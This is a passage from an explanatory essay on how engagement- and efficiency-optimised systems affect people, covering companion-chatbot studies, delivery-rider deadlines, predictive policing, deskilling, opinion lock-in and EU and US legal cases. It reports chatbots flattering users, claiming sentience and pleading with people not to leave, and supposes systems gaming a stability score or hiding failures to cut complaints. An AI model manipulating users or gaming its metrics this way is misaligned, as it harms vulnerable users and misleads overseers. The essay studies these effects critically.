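Character.AI offers chatbots that play friends, partners, therapists and fictional characters. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 of its American users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Most of the 62.9 per cent who dropped out had left Prolific, the recruitment website. People who initially used the chatbots more intensively were less likely to take the second survey, and the researchers applied a statistical correction for this.

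About a quarter of those who returned for the follow-up survey had stopped using the chatbots, so many users can leave. Among the rest, use tended to persist. People who reported interacting more intensively with the chatbots in the first survey later used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves.

The researchers propose that companionship with a chatbot lowers well-being by displacing time with other people. In the second survey, people who were one standard deviation higher on chatbot use were 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations lower on time spent with others in person. People who were one standard deviation higher on time with others were about 0.15 standard deviations higher on well-being. Multiplying the two gives an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, which would lower someone at the median by less than one percentile.

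Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that lower in-person contact is not the main explanation for the link between chatbot use and well-being, although they write that it is. After they account for contact, a link of 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations remains, more than twice the part that contact explains. The remaining link is not statistically significant, so it could be zero, but this doesn't show that it is zero.

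The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers measured contact with other people only in the second survey, along with the chatbot use and well-being it is supposed to connect. Someone who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends first and turned to a chatbot afterwards. The model adjusts for well-being at the start when predicting well-being a year later, but it does not test whether people who were unhappy at the start went on to use chatbots more.

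### Romance, goodbyes and long conversations

Surveys of ordinary users will include few of the worst cases. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) sought out such cases for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot conversations had involved delusions, such as the belief that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or awakened a conscious machine. Some of these people came from a support group, and one had died by suicide. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

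A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers compared how much of a conversation remained after each type. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the person or the chatbot, as after other messages. They continued more than 50 per cent longer after a message in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages.

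The romance may have kept people talking, or it may equally have been people already absorbed enough to go on for hours who declared their love. Moore and colleagues accept that they have found only a correlation. They also have no logs from people who flirted with a chatbot and came to no harm, so they can't say how often such conversations end badly. The labels matched the majority view of human reviewers only about 78 per cent of the time.

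Efforts to retain users should be easiest to see when a conversation ends. In a 2025 study that Moore and colleagues cite, Julian De Freitas and two co-authors found that companion apps use emotionally manipulative tactics when people try to leave. If a chatbot pleads with someone to stay, it is impossible to tell from its words alone whether it was instructed to, whether training rewarded long conversations, or whether it is imitating lovers in the fiction it learned from.

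Other pleas are easier to trace. In a 2025 message quoted by Shen and colleagues, Character.AI warned people who wanted to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". An employee presumably wrote this fixed message, so training isn't needed to explain it.

### Lonely people and the help they find

Some people turn to chatbots because they are already lonely or in distress. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for emotional support, and eight of them kept diaries for four weeks. Several had lost access to therapy or could not afford it. Others had friends but did not want to burden them. One participant wished they had a person to talk to instead.

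Most of them had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal matters without noticing. They valued getting immediate answers without being judged. Some worried about depending on the chatbot, or about hearing only their own side of an argument, but carried on because the alternatives were worse. For most, the chatbot filled gaps in their existing support without replacing it.

In a survey, this kind of coping could look like harm. A woman who loses her therapist in March and starts talking to a chatbot in April may well be lonelier in May, but still better off than she would have been without it. The interviews can't establish whether chatbots helped people in this way, because everyone in the study was already using them when it began and there was no comparison group.

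Moore and colleagues describe a randomised trial that gives better evidence of benefit. Adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had significantly fewer symptoms after using a therapy chatbot than similar people on a waiting list. The trial shows that talking to a chatbot need not make distressed people worse, but this chatbot was designed for treatment, so the result doesn't show that a character playing someone's girlfriend would also help.

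### Separating the explanations

To find out whether chatbots cause loneliness or attract lonely people, researchers could give a companion app to a random half of a group of lonely volunteers and make the other half wait six months. They could also pay a random group of heavy users to talk to their chatbots less, as in the social media experiment. If those users then saw more of their friends, the chatbot had probably been displacing time with them. If they just spent more evenings alone, it had probably been giving them company they would otherwise have lacked. More frequent surveys would help show whether loneliness or chatbot use rises first, but something else, such as a divorce, could still cause both.

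Even a clear answer to whether people become dependent on chatbots would not show whether optimising for engagement causes it. Vecchione and colleagues describe chatbots as optimised for engagement and blame that for some of the reliance users described to them, but researchers can't learn from user interviews what a company rewarded in training. A chatbot trained only to give accurate, considerate answers would still be available at any hour and would still respond patiently when a user raised the same problem again. People might come to depend on it for those reasons alone.

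To show that a chatbot's training objective affects dependence, researchers would have to vary the objective and measure dependence in the same experiment. Chai varied what its reward model predicted, but it only measured conversation length and return visits. The MIT and OpenAI trial measured dependence while varying the chatbot's voice and the conversation topic. A company could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning users to versions of a chatbot that differ only in how much the training rewards return visits. Some months later, it could ask them how hard they would find it to stop using the chatbot and how often they see their friends.

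## What happens when the target is efficiency or stability?

Feeds and chatbots make more money when people keep using them. Many other systems aim instead to get the same work done with less time, money or staff. Flattering or provoking people does little to serve that aim, but people have to meet the targets these systems set, and records of their work may help set the next targets.

### Delivery riders and the missing minutes

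In September 2020, the Chinese magazine Renwu published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", a six-month investigation that the journal Chuang (2020) translated into English. On the two main food-delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, software assigns riders their orders, usually three to five at once, plans their routes and sets their deadlines. A gig rider who is even a minute late loses half the fee.

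A former Meituan station manager recalled that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Renwu interviewed more than 30 riders, who said that times for the same distance had fallen by 15 to 20 minutes in three years, according to Shine's *Delivery riders trending for wrong reasons*.

Riders kept up by breaking traffic laws. One in Shanghai said he rode against traffic on almost every order, saving about five minutes each time. Another estimated that obeying the law would halve the number of orders he could deliver. According to Chuang's summary, the platforms used riders' data to refine their systems, and machine learning kept optimising for shorter times.

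An invented example shows how these two facts could form a loop. Suppose the software sets each deadline at the average time of recent trips, and a lawful trip takes 40 minutes on average. About half the trips are late, so riders start going against the traffic. This saves five minutes, and most of them arrive on time. The software then averages the new trip times and sets the deadline at 35 minutes. About half the trips are late again, but now a rider who obeys the law is late on most trips. As in performative prediction, the software's estimate has helped to produce the data that confirm it.

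The riders' accounts can't show how much of the real reduction happened this way. The station manager also remembered three "speed up" notices from Meituan, which suggests that people at the company decided at least some of the cuts. Meituan's engineers also named cost as a goal, and wrote that four riders could now handle orders that had once needed five. A researcher at China Labour Bulletin, quoted in The Nation, said of the crashes: "We cannot frame it as an accident. It is something designed in the system."

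Police in Chengdu reported 196 traffic accidents involving delivery riders in 2018, with 155 casualties. Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who has been in contact with nearly a hundred riders, considers the shrinking deadlines the most important cause. But the police figures don't account for the number of deliveries. Meituan alone delivered 2.5 billion orders in the third quarter of 2019, and a fast-growing industry would have more accidents even if its deadlines never changed.

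The deadlines also affected customers. One told Renwu that he used to watch television happily while waiting for food, but now found the wait unbearable because the app promised unrealistic times.

Both platforms responded almost at once. Ele.me let customers offer a rider five or ten extra minutes, and said it would stop punishing riders with good records when they were late, according to Sixth Tone. Meituan promised an eight-minute buffer, and longer deadlines or a halt to orders in bad weather. The changes were small, as the headline of Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) indicates. Critics said that Ele.me was shifting its responsibility to customers, and riders complained that Meituan had not fixed its unrealistic routes.

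In July 2021, Chinese government agencies told platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm" and to relax their deadlines. National rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require platforms to protect workers' rights when software assigns orders and sets pay and hours. Neither measure necessarily stops the software from learning from illegal shortcuts, but adding a buffer to the deadline can make the shortcuts unnecessary. In the invented example, the buffer would raise the deadline from 35 minutes to 43, which a lawful rider could usually meet. These details affect many people, since Meituan had 7.45 million registered riders in 2024, according to a University of Chicago paper by Jessie Zhang.

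### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Police forces have used software to predict where patrols will find the most crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this mathematically, with one officer covering two neighbourhoods, A and B.

The model represents the police records as an urn containing a red ball for each incident in A and a black ball for each incident in B. Every morning the software draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of that colour, which makes the same neighbourhood more likely to come up the next day. The officer can't find any crimes in the other neighbourhood that day.

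Suppose crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, but the urn starts with three red balls and one black. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value that averages 75 per cent, so the software never arrives at an even split to match the equal crime rates. If an officer would instead find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, that small difference compounds until nearly every patrol goes to B.

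Nobody's behaviour has to change here, whereas the riders in the delivery example changed how they rode. Crime stays the same in both neighbourhoods, but the police's understanding of it becomes inaccurate.

Residents also report crimes to the police, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues show that this weakens the loop without removing it. They give a formula for the long-run share of patrols, which we can apply to the neighbourhoods with rates of 10 and 11 per cent. A has 47.6 per cent of the crime, so it should get the same share of the patrols.

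| Weight on residents' reports | Patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |

The loop is therefore severe when almost all the records come from patrols, and slight when residents' reports get half the weight. This assumes that people in both neighbourhoods report crime equally readily. Drug offences are likely to be a problem, because they often have no victim to call the police. In another simulation, which used real police records, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the method behind PredPol, a commercial product, to drug policing in Oakland, California. They found that it kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

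The best-known field evidence comes from Los Angeles. In a 2018 paper, Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler compared days when officers used PredPol's maps with days when they used maps drawn by human crime analysts. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly. Officers made more arrests in the places the software picked, but those places also had more crime. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the result.

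The trial is evidence that the software was no more biased than the analysts. It isn't a good test of the loop, because the analysts also worked from police records and could have repeated the same errors. In addition, the software predicted burglary and car crime, which victims tend to report, and the model implies that the loop would be weak for such crimes.

### What happens to skill when the tool is off

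An efficient tool can change the person who uses it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI systems can now mark possible growths on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

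This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI could explain the fall. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) suspects that the two groups also differed in other ways. She also notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could strongly affect what they found. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change.

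A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a related but different measure.

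| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group's performance changed significantly. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but this comparison is loose because the measures differ.

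Both results could be right. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor used to prompts may look less carefully on a day without them, but recover once the prompts are gone for good. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a lost skill, but it would still matter to patients examined on days without AI.

Other studies are more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year study at a single centre in which doctors' performance in unassisted examinations did not decline, and those already good at finding adenomas improved somewhat. The tool's developers took part in that study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later did better than those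 who had trained without it, but the study compared only six doctors.

Any loss also has to be weighed against the tool's benefits. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 per cent when they didn't. If a hospital gained those eight points whenever it used AI and lost six points, as in Poland, whenever it didn't, it would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in more than about 43 per cent of examinations.

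Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning a new skill, unlike those doctors, who already had one. In this experiment by the AI company Anthropic, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot that was able to write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

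The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The largest difference was in debugging, probably because the group without AI had met more errors and had to fix them. AI did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some of them spent several minutes writing questions to the chatbot.

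Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second. A manager who counted finished tasks would have preferred the AI group, even though it learned less.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the chatbot. The four participants who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39 per cent. The seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, about the same as people without AI. But these groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have been the ones who asked only about concepts.

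The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what participants would remember or relearn a month later. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as they could, and people with more time might have read the chatbot's code more carefully. Many workplaces give the same instruction, though. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants in that study chose whether to ask for help, so those who did may have been weaker to begin with.

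### When the measure becomes the goal

Two riders in Renwu's report had come to judge themselves partly by the deadline. One changed his social media name to "Being late is for losers". The other, new to Beijing, obeyed every traffic rule, was late every day and concluded that he was incompetent.

Institutions can change in the same way, and did long before AI. *Rankings and Reactivity*, a 2007 article by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, describes how American law schools responded to the U.S. News & World Report rankings. Schools put more scholarship money into attracting applicants with high test scores. Some moved students with lower scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking did not count at the time. The magazine also asked academics and lawyers to rate each school's reputation. Those who knew little about a school could go by its previous rank, so one year's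 ranking helped to produce the next.

Some of this is ordinary gaming, as in Campbell's law. A dean can game a ranking while privately thinking it is nonsense. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change in his paper *Value Capture*. A person starts with rich and subtle values, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to reason with the simplified version instead. For example, someone who buys a step counter for her health may end up pursuing steps even when her knees hurt.

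We could tell the two apart by asking what would happen if the number disappeared. If the platform abolished deadlines, a rider who speeds only to avoid a fine would slow down, but one who had come to despise slowness might not. So the number can keep influencing people after a company stops enforcing it. Nguyen's argument doesn't depend on AI, but software can set targets more often and for each person. The magazine ranked a whole school once a year, while software can give each worker a personal target for every trip.

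### Why a stable society can score higher than a happier one

Telling a system to keep things stable can cause a different problem. Suppose a town asks a system to choose policies that keep its residents both satisfied and calm. Officials score each policy by the residents' average satisfaction minus half the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

Under the first policy, one resident has a satisfaction of 9 and another has 5. The average is 7 and the variance is 4, so the policy scores 7 − 2 = 5. The second policy holds both residents at 6, so the first loses three points and the other gains one. The average falls to 6, but the variance is zero, so the policy scores 6 and the system chooses it.

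Some people would defend that choice on the grounds of equality. But the system would choose the first policy if officials set the penalty below a quarter of the variance. Investors use similar formulas to trade some expected profit for a steadier return, but they do so with their own money, while the officials make the trade on behalf of the resident who would have been at 9.

The formula also treats any fall in variance as an improvement, whatever the cause. If the resident at 5 moves away or stops answering the survey, only the resident at 9 remains, and the first policy scores 9, the best result so far, although nobody is any happier. A system that could influence who stays or who answers would have an incentive to do so, much like the simulated recommender that lost its unpredictable users.

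### Sameness that nobody asked for

Opinions could also become more alike without anyone setting stability as a target. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the people they have influenced, until a population settles on beliefs that are hard to change.

In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number, and each keeps making new, imperfect measurements. They tell a chatbot what they believe and how sure they are. The chatbot combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice and become too confident. The chatbot then learns from their inflated confidence.

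Whether this runs away depends on trust. If there are *n* users, the chatbot gives each user's belief a weight of *a*, and each user gives the chatbot's belief a weight of *b*, the group fails to reach the truth whenever

*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, *a* and *b* need only be slightly above 0.1 each to cross the threshold. At or below it, new measurements eventually lead everyone to the right answer.

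The condition assumes that the chatbot's confidence grows with the number of people it hears from, which makes the condition look easy to meet. If the chatbot averaged its users' views instead, with *a* equal to 1/*n*, the condition would reduce to *b* > 1, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to shrink as a group grows.

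They also used a language model to simulate 100 people discussing four controversial questions from Reddit through a chatbot authority. The group always ended up close to one extreme. But the simulated people never received any new evidence, which might have changed their minds.

Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations that about 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured how varied the ideas were in what people typed, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The trend also turned downwards when the site switched to new versions of the models. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after these updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

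Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops happened. What people type also doesn't reliably show what they believe. For example, someone may start using a chatbot only for tax questions without changing any of her political opinions.

The evidence is stronger for writing. In a 2023 experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, people's essays became more alike when they wrote with a language model trained on human feedback, but not when they used a version without that training. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that ideas from AI made short stories better on average but more similar to one another. Different companies' models can also give similar answers. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models from several families responded to a request for a metaphor about time with one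 of two ideas.

None of these studies shows that people's opinions have converged outside the task. Two people can write similar essays with a chatbot and still vote for different parties.

### Systems told to keep things calm

There is little evidence about real AI systems whose target is social stability, and most of it doesn't isolate the effect of the target. The delivery platforms are similar in one respect, because they rate their stations partly on complaints and bad reviews. Renwu reported accounts of riders who climbed more than twenty storeys to avoid a bad review from a customer who wouldn't come down. The climb removed the customer's reason to complain by shifting the problem to the rider.

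In 2021 Facebook tried to reduce civic content, partly to make the feed calmer, but this barely changed how much political material pages and groups published. The result is weak evidence of what a more determined effort would do.

Governments have pursued stability more directly. In the 2023 paper *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja and three co-authors found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their areas, and that these purchases reduced later protests. This is field evidence that AI can help to suppress unrest, but the police bought the technology for political control, so the political effect was intended.

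The unintended version would look more like Christiano's forecast, in which police forces keep reported security high by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. A city that rewarded software for reducing complaints might get better services, or it might get a complaints form that people gave up on halfway through. The number of complaints would fall either way. The city could find out which had happened by regularly asking a random sample of residents what had gone wrong for them, without using their answers to reward the software.

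## Who is responsible for an effect nobody programmed?

If a city's software reduced complaints by wearing people out, an official could truthfully say that nobody had told it to. That might not help much in court, because people can be liable for many kinds of harm they never intended.

### How the law deals with unintended harm

People are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and so cause harm they could have foreseen. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm.

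Suppose Nadia's feed, which promotes worrying clips because they keep people scrolling, has a million users and gives one in a thousand of them an anxiety problem that costs $5,000 to treat. The expected harm is 1,000 × $5,000 = $5 million. If changing the ranker would prevent this and cost the company $2 million in lost advertising, the company should change it, whatever anyone intended. Courts rarely have such exact figures, though, and if the company didn't know about the anxiety, the dispute would be about whether it should have checked.

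Product liability law applies similar reasoning to designs. In many American states, claimants must show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design with less risk. This requirement suits feeds rather well, since companies regularly test rankers against each other and so have a record of the alternatives.

Claimants usually bring these cases after the harm has happened, and they have to prove what caused it. Legislators can avoid some of that difficulty by requiring companies to look for risks in advance or by banning a practice based on its effects, and the European Union has done both.

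### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, according to the text quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A regulator therefore need not show that anyone wanted the distortion.

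The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the ban's other conditions. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The European Commission's guidelines mostly rule out reading the word "purposefully" as a requirement of intent. According to the law firm DLA Piper, they do not require any human intent to deceive. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that a technique counts as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence behaviour or "objectively" aims to. One example in the guidelines is a system that influences people's behaviour by using background sounds or images to alter their moods, for instance by making them more anxious. Merely incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban.

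That is close to Nadia's feed, but the ban might still not cover it. A regulator could argue that the ranker objectively aims to worry people, while the company could call the worry a by-product. The regulator would also have to show that significant harm was likely. An hour of scrolling that Nadia regrets probably wouldn't be enough, but a worsening eating disorder might be.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's ban can cover subliminal techniques that people are aware of but can't resist. Defining manipulation as hidden influence could exclude these techniques.

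Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also covers both objectives and effects, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Gullibility is not on the list, so the ban might not protect people like the simulated users a chatbot learned to single out in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

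### TikTok and the duty to assess risks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess every year the systemic risks of their design and algorithms. These include risks to elections, public debate, children and mental well-being. The platforms must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. A platform can therefore break the law by failing to look for a risk, even if nobody can identify a person the platform has harmed.

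The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. Two years later, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) set out the Commission's first finding about how the app holds people's attention, covering infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission found that TikTok had not properly assessed whether these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It also found that users could easily dismiss TikTok's time-management tools and that parental controls demanded time and skill from parents.

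The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen breaks and adapt its recommender. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* described a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever a person interacts with. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

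This finding bears more directly on what the algorithm is told to maximise. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission believes that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit choices to see less of something. A girl who presses "not interested" on one weight-loss video but watches three others to the end may therefore keep getting them. The Commission's case doesn't depend on showing that TikTok steered users. It suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences and stop using viewing time to recommend videos.

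TikTok again denies the findings. Its spokesperson called them "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok or an auditor could help settle the dispute over user control by giving accounts the same viewing history, pressing "not interested" in half of them, and comparing the feeds afterwards.

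Both findings are still preliminary. By late November TikTok had received no fine under the DSA, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios hacia* (2026). TikTok can examine the Commission's file, reply in writing or offer changes that the Commission might accept. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

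Meta ended an EU case without a fine by promising to simplify how Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content. In a separate investigation, the EU is still examining whether the platforms are addictive, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

Critics think the process is too slow. Drawing on research by Amnesty International, Dittmer (2026) objects in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that regulators have to prove a breach without having set clear standards first. She would prefer binding design rules that companies have to prove they follow.

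### Verdicts and a settlement in the United States

In the United States, Section 230 of a 1996 law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Many claimants therefore sue over a platform's design or over what the company has said about its safety.

In March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded one plaintiff almost $6 million, according to QOSHE's *Two verdicts in two days* (2026). The Los Angeles verdict is the more direct precedent for harm that nobody intended, because the New Mexico verdict was about Meta misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young people.

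New Mexico had also asked for an order to end a "public nuisance", a legal category that traditionally covers problems such as polluted waterways. Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court (2026) ruled on this request in August. He compared Meta's platforms to a factory, saying that their harmful effects on children spread to families, schools and hospitals as pollution would (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). Meta had argued that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to air or water, and that young people in the state also use other platforms.

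The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment and prevention. Users under 18 in the state may spend at most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram, about three hours a day, and Meta must hide like counts and pause notifications overnight and during school hours. But he refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, even though the state argued that they create harmful feedback loops, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) explains that he cited Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He left infinite scroll and autoplay alone for the same reasons. Meta said it would appeal.

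On 10 August, a federal appeals court let thousands of other lawsuits over addictive use proceed. Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok had argued that Section 230 made them immune, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. The ruling does not establish that the companies harmed anyone.

Meta then settled with 52 attorneys general on 26 August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California. It admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion, with $12 billion guaranteed. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports Meta's own, slightly higher figures of $12.7 billion guaranteed and another $5.3 billion that depends on its competitors. When Meta announced the agreement, a judge still had to approve it.

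Under the settlement, users under 18 get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Texas Public Radio's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept equivalent obligations, the daily limit falls to one hour and Meta pays the rest of the money. The condition protects Meta from losing teenagers to less restricted apps, a risk that the browser-extension experiment with toxic posts also suggested.

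| Case in 2026 | Result so far | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, EU, February | Preliminary finding | Commission wants the recommender adapted |
| TikTok, EU, November | Preliminary finding | Commission suggests disabling viewing time as a signal |
| Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles, March | Damages of almost $6 million | None ordered |
| Meta, New Mexico, August | $567 million and design changes, Meta to appeal | Judge refused to order any |
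| Meta, multistate settlement, August | Up to about $17 billion or $18 billion, and design changes | Teenagers can choose a feed that is not personalised |

None of the American remedies changes the objective of the default feed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* describes the ranked feed as "largely untouched" by the settlement. Meta must only remind teenagers four times a year that they can choose a chronological feed, and few are likely to choose it. In the EU, which already requires this kind of choice, only 0.2 per cent of TikTok's users choose the feed without personalisation, according to an official quoted by Politico, as relayed by Infobae.

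Once a teenager has used up her two hours, the time limits stop the ranker from gaining any more viewing time from her that day. But if she would otherwise watch for 40 minutes, the ranker can still triple her viewing before she reaches the limit, so most of the incentive to keep her watching remains.

### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell people that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours. A New York law in force since November 2025 also requires a procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion isn't human.

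These laws regulate how a chatbot behaves, not what its developer rewards in training. An earlier version of the Californian bill would have restricted giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed this provision. A company could therefore train a companion to maximise return visits and still comply, as long as it gave the warnings and handled crises properly.

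The New Mexico order goes further, but it applies only to Meta and only in that state. It requires the company to prevent children from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations lasted longer after romantic messages, so a chatbot rewarded for long conversations might learn to produce them. The order forbids the behaviour but does not change what the chatbot is rewarded for. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that Meta has no deadline to comply. The multistate settlement does not cover chatbots.

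### What a company knows

It is easier to argue that a company is responsible for an effect once the company has seen it in its own data. The company chose the objective and can change it. If its tests show that the objective harms some users, and it keeps the objective because the metrics are good, it has knowingly accepted that harm. It can be responsible for the harm without wanting it, just as a factory owner can be responsible for polluting a river without wanting to.

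Some companies have known a good deal about the effects of their systems. Facebook's researchers warned that its 2018 ranking change was rewarding outrage, and Nikita Bier has said that X knew its reply predictor was promoting ragebait. At the trial in Oakland, the former Facebook engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that the company's internal research showed young users having harmful experiences much more often than it disclosed. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* also describes an internal document showing that only 1.8 per cent of teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature the head of Instagram had publicly promoted. Meta denied the states' allegations, and the settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide.

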